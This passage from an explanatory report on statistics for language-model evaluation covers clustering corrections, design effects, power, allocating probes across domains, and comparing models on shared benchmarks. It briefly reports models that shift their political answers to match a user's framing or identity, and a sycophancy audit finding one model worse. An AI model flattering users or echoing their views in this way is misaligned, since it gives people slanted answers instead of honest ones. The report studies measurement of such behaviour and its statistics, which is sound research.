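*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models adopt the political position that a user's question suggests. One experiment changed only the vocabulary, for instance from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". Another built a political premise into the prompt, such as immigration's pressure on public services or its contribution to economic growth. The study tested ten models with multiple-choice and open questions, which made 40 comparisons, and scored each answer on a five-point scale.

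Averaging the scores for each topic in each country gave 23 pairs of averages per comparison, and all 40 comparisons were significant in paired t-tests. However, the 23 pairs cover only ten topics, because most topics appear in all three countries. After clustering by topic, 38 comparisons remained significant. The other two measured the effect of a premise in multiple-choice questions, which was 0.37 points for Command A (p = 0.10) and 0.34 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (p = 0.16).

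The two effects that lost significance are smaller than most of the others, but size alone doesn't explain the loss, since a vocabulary effect of only 0.16 points stayed significant. Its standard error must have been about a third as large as theirs, so it was much more consistent across topics. This is probably because the two versions of a vocabulary question differ by only a few words, whereas the researchers wrote the opposing premises as separate statements, and some pairs may be better matched than others.

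Many comparisons remained significant after the correction, partly because the averaging had already accounted for most of the correlation. Each topic had at most three averages, so clustering could multiply the standard error by no more than about 1.6, even if a topic's results were identical in every country. A correction applied to individual answers could have been far larger.

In a third experiment, the models received the user's politics, race, gender, age and education, in 2,700 combinations. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. Several effects of race and age were much smaller and were no longer significant after clustering. With thousands of answers per topic, an uncorrected test can detect a tiny difference that occurs in only a few topics.

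### What separated the outcomes

The table below gives the main comparison from each study. Some values of ρ and some standard error ratios are approximate because they are derived from published intervals.

| Study | Probes and clusters | ρ | Standard error multiplied by | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schröder, third round | 889 programs, 25 templates | 0.06–0.24 | 1.8–3.0 | Gain in 4 of 4 lineages | Gain in 1 of 4 (two-sided) |
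| *DiagnosticIQ*, top two models | 5,180 questions, 118 rules | 0.1 for the difference | 2.3 | Leader called distinguishable | Inseparable, p = 0.51 |
| Keough | 8,830 responses, 350 prompts | 0.17 | Up to 2.3 | Gemini 2.5 worse | Same |
| *What Proves You Wrong* | 1,200 comparisons, 200 groups | 0.05–0.12 | 1.1–1.3 | Ranking of four models | Same |
| Długosz and colleagues | 5,100 problems, 100 templates | Not reported | Not reported | Drops reported across 25 models | Significant change in 8 of 20 retested |
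| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | 23 pairs of averages, 10 topics | Not reported | At most 1.6 | 40 of 40 significant | 38 of 40 significant |

The self-training study and the sycophancy audit had similar correlations and similar numbers of probes per cluster (36 and 25). Their outcomes differed because Keough's main effect was about 14 uncorrected standard errors from zero, while Schröder's third-round gains were between 3 and 7. Only the gain closest to 7 passed the two-sided test.

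A result keeps its significance at the 0.05 level only if the original z statistic is larger than 1.96 times the square root of the design effect. This translates into a much stricter threshold for the uncorrected two-sided p-value:

| Design effect | Uncorrected p-value must be below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 0.0000000006 |

These thresholds are useful when a paper reports only an uncorrected p-value. Miller's figures imply a design effect of 9.3 for the reading test DROP, and with a design effect that large, even an uncorrected p-value of one in a million would not be significant after correction. The thresholds assume many clusters and should be stricter when there are only a few.

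The number of probes per cluster matters most when ρ is small. The correction was modest for the research-idea comparisons because each group had only six, but a ρ of 0.001 nearly doubled the variance in the MMLU-Pro rankings, which had hundreds of questions per subject.

### Why six studies do not give a rate

These six studies do not show how often a correction would change published results. Five report corrections by the original researchers, who were careful enough to look for the problem. Researchers whose main finding disappears may rewrite the paper around something else or never publish it, which would make corrections look more harmless than they are. But people who reanalyse someone else's data tend to choose claims they already doubt. We don't know which bias is larger.

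Even if the six were a random sample, two changed verdicts out of six would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 4% to 78% (exact binomial interval). Which group a result belongs in is also partly a matter of judgement. The leading position in *DiagnosticIQ* counts as a changed verdict because it was claimed in the appendix, although the simplest uncorrected test never supported it.

No survey has measured the share directly. Existing reviews mostly count how often researchers test for significance. Długosz and colleagues cite one by Garces Arias and colleagues (2025), who found that statistical checks became less common between 2022 and 2024 in evaluations of generated text. They also cite Vaugrante and colleagues (2024), who retested several advanced prompting techniques and mostly found no significant improvement over simpler prompts. That work suggests many reported differences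 are weaker than they look, but it doesn't separate the effect of clustering from that of not testing.

A proper survey would draw published studies at random and recalculate their results from individual answers with cluster labels. Recalculation is possible for the sycophancy audit, because Keough released the scored responses, but not for the fresh exam in the self-training study, because Schröder published only the totals. A survey limited to studies with open data would again favour the more careful researchers, so it would probably underestimate how many results would change.

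## Power against validity: how many domains and how many probes

Correcting for clustering makes significant results rarer, but much of the power it seems to remove existed only because the uncorrected test's false-positive rate was above 5%. The power of a valid test depends mainly on the number of domains.

### Power at the same false-positive rate

The design of the invented data has ten domains of 20 probes each, with a ρ of 0.15. If the model's "yes" rate averages 60% over domains in general, the binomial test would give a significant difference from 50% about 68% of the time, while a test with the correct standard error would give one only about 30% of the time.

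Both tests use the total number of "yes" answers and differ only in the cutoff, so they have the same power at any given false-positive rate. The binomial test rejects when the total is roughly 14 or more away from 100, which happens about 32% of the time if the true average is 50%. Moving the cutoff to about 27 away from 100 reduces that rate to 5% and gives the corrected test. Moving it back to 14 would restore the 68% power, but also the 32% false-positive rate.

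This comparison assumes that the analyst knows ρ. Estimating the variance from ten domains lowers the power further, from 30% to about 26% for a t-test on the domain averages. The gap narrows as the number of domains grows.

### The limit set by the number of domains

For G domains of m probes each, the variance of the average can be written as

Var(average) = p(1 − p)/G × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Adding probes to each domain shrinks only the term (1 − ρ)/m. As m grows, the variance falls toward p(1 − p)ρ/G but never below it. The table illustrates this for p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.15. The last column gives the power of a t-test on domain averages at the 0.05 level if the true average is 60%.

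| Domains × probes per domain | Standard error | Equivalent independent probes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 20 | 0.069 | 52 | 26% |
| 20 × 10 | 0.054 | 85 | 43% |
| 40 × 5 | 0.045 | 125 | 60% |
| 200 × 1 | 0.035 | 200 | 82% |
| 10 × unlimited | 0.061 | 67 | 32% |

Two hundred probes in 20 domains give a more precise average than any number of probes in 10 domains. With one probe in each of 200 independently chosen domains, the ordinary binomial test is valid without an estimate of ρ. But that design gives almost no information about any single domain.

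Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, point out that a fixed number of clusters limits how small a difference a trial can detect, however many people each cluster contains. With ten domains of 20 probes each, the smallest difference from 50% that a t-test would detect 80% of the time is about 20 percentage points. Unlimited probes per domain would lower it only to about 18.

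The limit can also be expressed as a minimum number of clusters, as Copas and Hooper (2021) do in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*. For a single average, 80% power to detect a difference d at the 0.05 level requires

G > ρ × p(1 − p) × (2.80/d)²

where 2.80 is the sum of the normal cutoffs for significance (1.96) and for 80% power (0.84). Detecting 60% against 50% with a ρ of 0.15 takes at least 29 domains, or about 31 with a t-test, even with unlimited probes in each.

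Comparisons between separate groups of clusters need more clusters. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, a trial with five clusters per group can't have 80% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation if the intracluster correlation ρ is above 0.079.

### Dividing a fixed budget

New domains usually cost more than new probes. An evaluator may have to find someone who knows the subject and write a new scoring guide. If a domain costs c₁ and each probe costs c₂, the total cost is G(c₁ + c₂m). Multiplying this by the variance removes G, and the product is smallest when

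m = √( (c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

If a domain costs ten times as much as a probe and ρ is 0.15, the best number of probes per domain is √(10 × 0.85/0.15), or about 7.5. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, derive the same formula for household surveys. Their table gives eight interviews per cluster for a ρ of 0.14 and seven for 0.16. In the eight countries they examined, a cluster cost between 10 and 52 times as much as an interview, because staff had to travel to each cluster and list its households.

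If a domain costs ten times as much as a probe, the invented study costs as much as 300 probes. Seventeen domains of seven probes each (119 probes in total) would cost slightly less, the equivalent of 289 probes, and reduce the standard error from 0.069 to 0.063. Writing 20 probes per domain would be the best choice only if a domain cost about 70 times as much as a probe.

The formula is useful even when ρ is uncertain. In the invented data, the 95% interval for ρ is 0.05 to 0.42, which puts the best number of probes per domain between 4 and 14. If ρ really is 0.15, any number in that range costs at most about 12% more than the best one for the same precision. When in doubt, the evaluator should choose more domains, because the formula does not account for how hard it is to estimate a variance from only a few domains.

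The same reasoning applies when the cluster is a single prompt and the probes are repeated samples. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed published results for two Llama 3 models, with 10,000 attempts at each mathematics problem. The attempts were independent once the problem was fixed, but problems differed so much in difficulty that ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61. For estimating average accuracy, 10,000 attempts at a problem gave about as much information as two independent observations. Bay and Yearick recommend taking about two samples per problem and using the rest of the budget for more problems.

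*AMEL* (2026), a study of how accumulated messages affect models' judgements, analysed 8,387 cells from 63 items. Each cell combines an item with a model and a set of conditions, such as the length of the context. With a ρ of 0.066, the cells are equivalent to about 870 independent ones, close to the maximum for 63 items of 63/0.066, or about 955. Doubling the number of cells per item would add only about 40 to the effective sample size. Spreading the same number of cells over twice as many items would raise the effective sample size to about 1,570.

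*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) plans this division for MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the paper's estimate, so its procedure uses extra calls on new questions first. It adds rewordings only after using the 170 questions left over from a 30-question pilot.

Ignoring clustering when planning a study can leave it with much less power than its sample size suggests. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) tested whether models edit code better when a reviewer's comments quote the relevant lines. The original power calculation treated every pair of runs as independent and gave a requirement of at most 92 pairs per model. The experiment produced 468 pairs per model, from 36 tasks repeated 13 times,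 but the design effects for the paired differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. With a design effect of 12.4, the 468 pairs are equivalent to about 38 independent pairs, barely more than the number of tasks. Lamberti concludes that raising the power would have required more tasks rather than more repetitions.

### Predicting precision from earlier results

These calculations require a value of ρ before the study begins. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (November 2026) tested whether earlier results can supply one. A source here is whatever related problems share, such as a template or a software repository. Qiu estimated ρ from one set of results, predicted how much more a score would vary if the same number of problems came from fewer sources, and checked the predictions against repeated draws from other data.

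A small model answered problems from 250 templates in the mathematics benchmark GSM-Symbolic, and each simulated evaluation drew 100 of these problems. The table shows how much the model's accuracy varied between draws, and how often two kinds of 95% interval contained its score on the whole pool.

| Templates × problems | Standard deviation | Interval assuming independence | Interval from resampling templates |
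|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

Results for variants of the same template were strongly correlated (ρ ≈ 0.74). The usual design effect formula, applied to a pilot on 15 of the original questions behind the templates, predicted that the score's standard deviation would be 2.77 times as large with ten templates as with 100. The actual ratio on the held-out questions was 3.52. Most of the gap arose because the 100-template design used a large share of the available templates, so its score varied less than the formula assumes. Qiu's prediction after correcting for this was 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions, and individual predictions were off by between −13% and +16%.

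The other main test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, with public results for 129 systems. Tasks from the same repository were only weakly correlated, with a typical ρ of 0.034. Even so, 40 tasks, 20 from each of two repositories, were only as informative as about 26 tasks drawn at random. Results from ten earlier systems predicted the increase in standard deviation to within 3% for a typical new system, provided the tasks came from at least two repositories. Results from three earlier systems predicted it nearly as well. The predictions were less accurate for individual systems, because each has its own ρ.

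Earlier results can also help when a study has too few domains to estimate the variation between them. When the 40 programming tasks came from two repositories, intervals from resampling repositories contained the correct score 53% of the time. With one repository, the intervals never contained it, because every resample was identical. Multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of a design effect from earlier results raised coverage to 94% or 95%. On GSM-Symbolic, the same method gave 93% to 98% coverage for the designs with fewer templates.

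This works only if the earlier ρ suits the new study. It failed for a different score, whether at least one of 16 attempts is correct. With ten templates, the widened intervals for that score contained the true value only 76% of the time. Pilots also need enough source questions. With six questions, most predictions for the ten-template design had errors between −38% and +20%. The 15-question pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one full evaluation, so it is worth running only if several later evaluations will use the result.

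### Comparing two models on the same probes

When two models answer the same probes, the relevant correlation, ρ_D, is the one between the models' score differences on two probes in the same domain. If both models have the same ρ and similar "yes" rates,

ρ_D = ρ × (1 − r_domain)/(1 − r_probe)

Here r_domain is the correlation between the two models' underlying domain rates, and r_probe is the correlation between their scores on the same probe. Suppose ρ is 0.15 and r_probe is 0.5. If the models are strong and weak in nearly the same domains (r_domain = 0.9), ρ_D is 0.03. If their domain rates are unrelated (r_domain = 0), ρ_D is 0.30, twice the ρ of either model. With ten domains of 20 probes, the standard error of the difference would be 4.4 points in the first case and 9.2 points in the second. Using the same prompts for every model, as *Who Gets Named* did, therefore removes only the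 variation that the models share.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects. A regression with a separate shift for each subject gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two models, about the same as if the two models had answered different questions. Adding a shift for each question lowered it to 0.0130. The subject shifts cancel out of every comparison because they are the same for all models, and most of the gain in precision comes from matching individual questions.

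However, both regressions assume that ρ_D is zero, meaning that the gap between two models does not vary by subject. The figure of 0.0130 is therefore close to 0.0128, the ordinary paired standard error without a correction for clustering. An analyst who wants to generalise to other subjects should also include a separate shift for each combination of model and subject.

Kotawala examined the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro. He called a gap resolved if the benchmark was large enough to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time at the 0.05 level. Four gaps were unresolved when he treated the 12,032 questions as independent, and six were unresolved when he clustered the questions by subject. Other groupings gave different counts.

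| Grouping of the questions | Unresolved gaps, out of nine |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| 14 random groups | 4 |
| 28 half-subjects | 5 |
| 14 subjects | 6 |
| 4 levels of difficulty | 9 |

The count of nine is probably too high, because Kotawala measured difficulty from the same models' answers. The increase from four does not depend on one unusual subject. Leaving out each subject in turn gave five or six unresolved gaps, and 99.9% of resamples of the subjects gave at least five.

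An unresolved gap may still be significant, since significance requires a result at least 1.96 standard errors from zero and resolution requires at least 2.8. The published figures imply that the fourth-ranked model's 6.6-point lead over the fifth is still about 2.6 standard errors after clustering, with a p-value of about 0.02 from a t distribution. Clustering raises the p-value for the fifth model's 1.9-point lead over the sixth from 0.00006 to more than 0.1, so the evidence for that lead largely disappears.

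Kotawala calculates that resolving that second gap would take about 39,000 questions if the number of questions per subject stays the same, which means about 45 subjects. Even unlimited questions in the existing 14 subjects would not be enough to resolve either gap.

Copas and Hooper show that when an evaluator can't use the same domains for both conditions, the condition with the higher ρ should get more of the clusters. If ρ is 0.10 in the first condition and 0.01 in the second, with equal variances, the first should get about three-quarters of the clusters but only about half of the observations.

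### When the correction is too large

Using too large a ρ can make a test far too cautious. Suppose an evaluator checks whether a new version of a model gives harmful answers more often than the old one, with the design above and a ρ_D of 0.03. If harmful answers are 10 percentage points more common in the new version, a test with the correct standard error detects this about 62% of the time. An evaluator who applies the single-model ρ of 0.15 to the differences would detect it only about 21% of the time, and the false-positive rate would fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

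Clusters that are too coarse also waste power. If the ten domains are independent, merging them into five pairs does not change the expected variance but leaves less information for estimating that variance. The t-test's cutoff rises from 2.26 to 2.78 standard errors, and its power to detect a true rate of 70% falls from about 80% to 65%. A sign-flip test on five clusters could not reach the 0.05 level. Tests on coarse clusters can also be invalid if the analyst uses a clustered standard error without adjusting for the small number of clusters. *GYROval* gives false-positive rates of 8% to 12% for such tests at a nominal 5% level with 11 to 20 clusters.

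A correction may also be unnecessary even when the formula fits the data well. Qiu divided MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each simulated evaluation took all the problems from 12 of these combinations, scores varied greatly because the mix changed, and the design effect predicted the increase in variation fairly well (3.14 times, against an actual 2.87). When every evaluation had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, ordinary intervals contained the correct score 99% of the time. If an evaluator keeps the mix fixed and the claim covers only tests with that mix, the groups are fixed strata and need no correction. The same applies to MMLU-Pro if the claim covers only its 14 subjects.

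### Choosing the analysis in advance

Several groupings and tests are defensible, so an analyst can often get a preferred answer by choosing among them after seeing the results. If two valid tests each have a 5% false-positive rate, reporting whichever gives the lower p-value can produce false positives up to 10% of the time. An analyst who dislikes an alarming result can instead pick the coarsest clusters, which would look careful but hide real problems.

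Small differences in method can decide whether a borderline result is significant. Mandujano Reyes made 15 comparisons between models, so each needed a p-value below about 0.0033. The difference between Mistral-7B and Yi-6B met that threshold with a paired test but narrowly missed it in the regression, with a p-value of 0.0034. A reader has no reason to treat these as different findings, but an analyst free to choose the test could report the difference as either significant or not significant.

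An analysis plan should name the clusters, the test, the significance level and the comparisons before anyone sees the answers. Kotawala, for example, fixed in advance whether to correct for comparisons between neighbouring models or between all pairs. Other groupings are still useful if the paper labels them as checks. A pilot can guide the choice of clusters if its answers are left out of the final test.

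The plan should also specify when data collection stops, because testing repeatedly until a result is significant produces false positives too. Leaderboards that keep adding results can't fix a stopping point. Kotawala applies a test that remains valid whenever the analyst stops, but on MMLU-Pro it needs about 2.15 times as many questions.

### Missed problems and false alarms

In safety testing, missing a real problem may be much worse than a false alarm, which often leads only to a second round of tests. This is a good argument for a higher significance level, but not for ignoring correlation. The binomial test catches more problems only because its actual false-alarm rate is higher than the reported 5%. A valid test at a 20% level also accepts more false alarms to catch more problems, but it reports the false-alarm rate correctly.

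Suppose a "yes" rate above 50% counts as a problem. A one-sided t-test on ten domains of 20 probes would detect a true rate of 60% about 39% of the time at the 5% level and 73% at the 20% level. If 20 of every 100 models had this problem and the rest were exactly at 50%, testing at the 20% level instead of the 5% level would catch about seven more problems and add 12 false alarms. The 20% level would be the better choice if missing a problem were at least about twice as bad as a false alarm. Adding domains would reduce the number of missed problems without adding false alarms, so it is preferable when feasible.

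With so little power, a non-significant result is weak evidence of safety. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) makes the same point about studies in which people choose between two models' answers, where inconclusive results are often due to too few judgements rather than equally good models. Detecting a 55% preference 90% of the time takes about 1,050 independent judgements. With 20 judgements per domain and a ρ of 0.15, it would take about 4,000 judgements from around 200 domains.

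Reporting the smallest effect a design could reliably detect shows this limit. In one of Lamberti's follow-up experiments, which used 18 tasks, one model's share of correct edits rose by 27.6 points when comments were reworded. For that model, the design could reliably detect only effects of about 35 points or more, so Lamberti treats the result as neither established nor ruled out.

An individual domain can also show a clear effect when the overall average is inconclusive. In the invented data, the model said "yes" to 19 of 20 probes in the first domain. The two-sided binomial p-value for that domain alone is 0.00004, or 0.0004 after multiplying by ten to correct for checking ten domains. If the probes within the domain are independent draws and "yes" is a harmful answer, the developer has good reason to act, even though the p-value for the overall average was 0.11. Kaur describes a similar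 case in the Claude 2 model card, where one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of the answers sampled for it. A prompt that disrupts the model that often needs fixing, even if only four of 328 prompts caused any problem.
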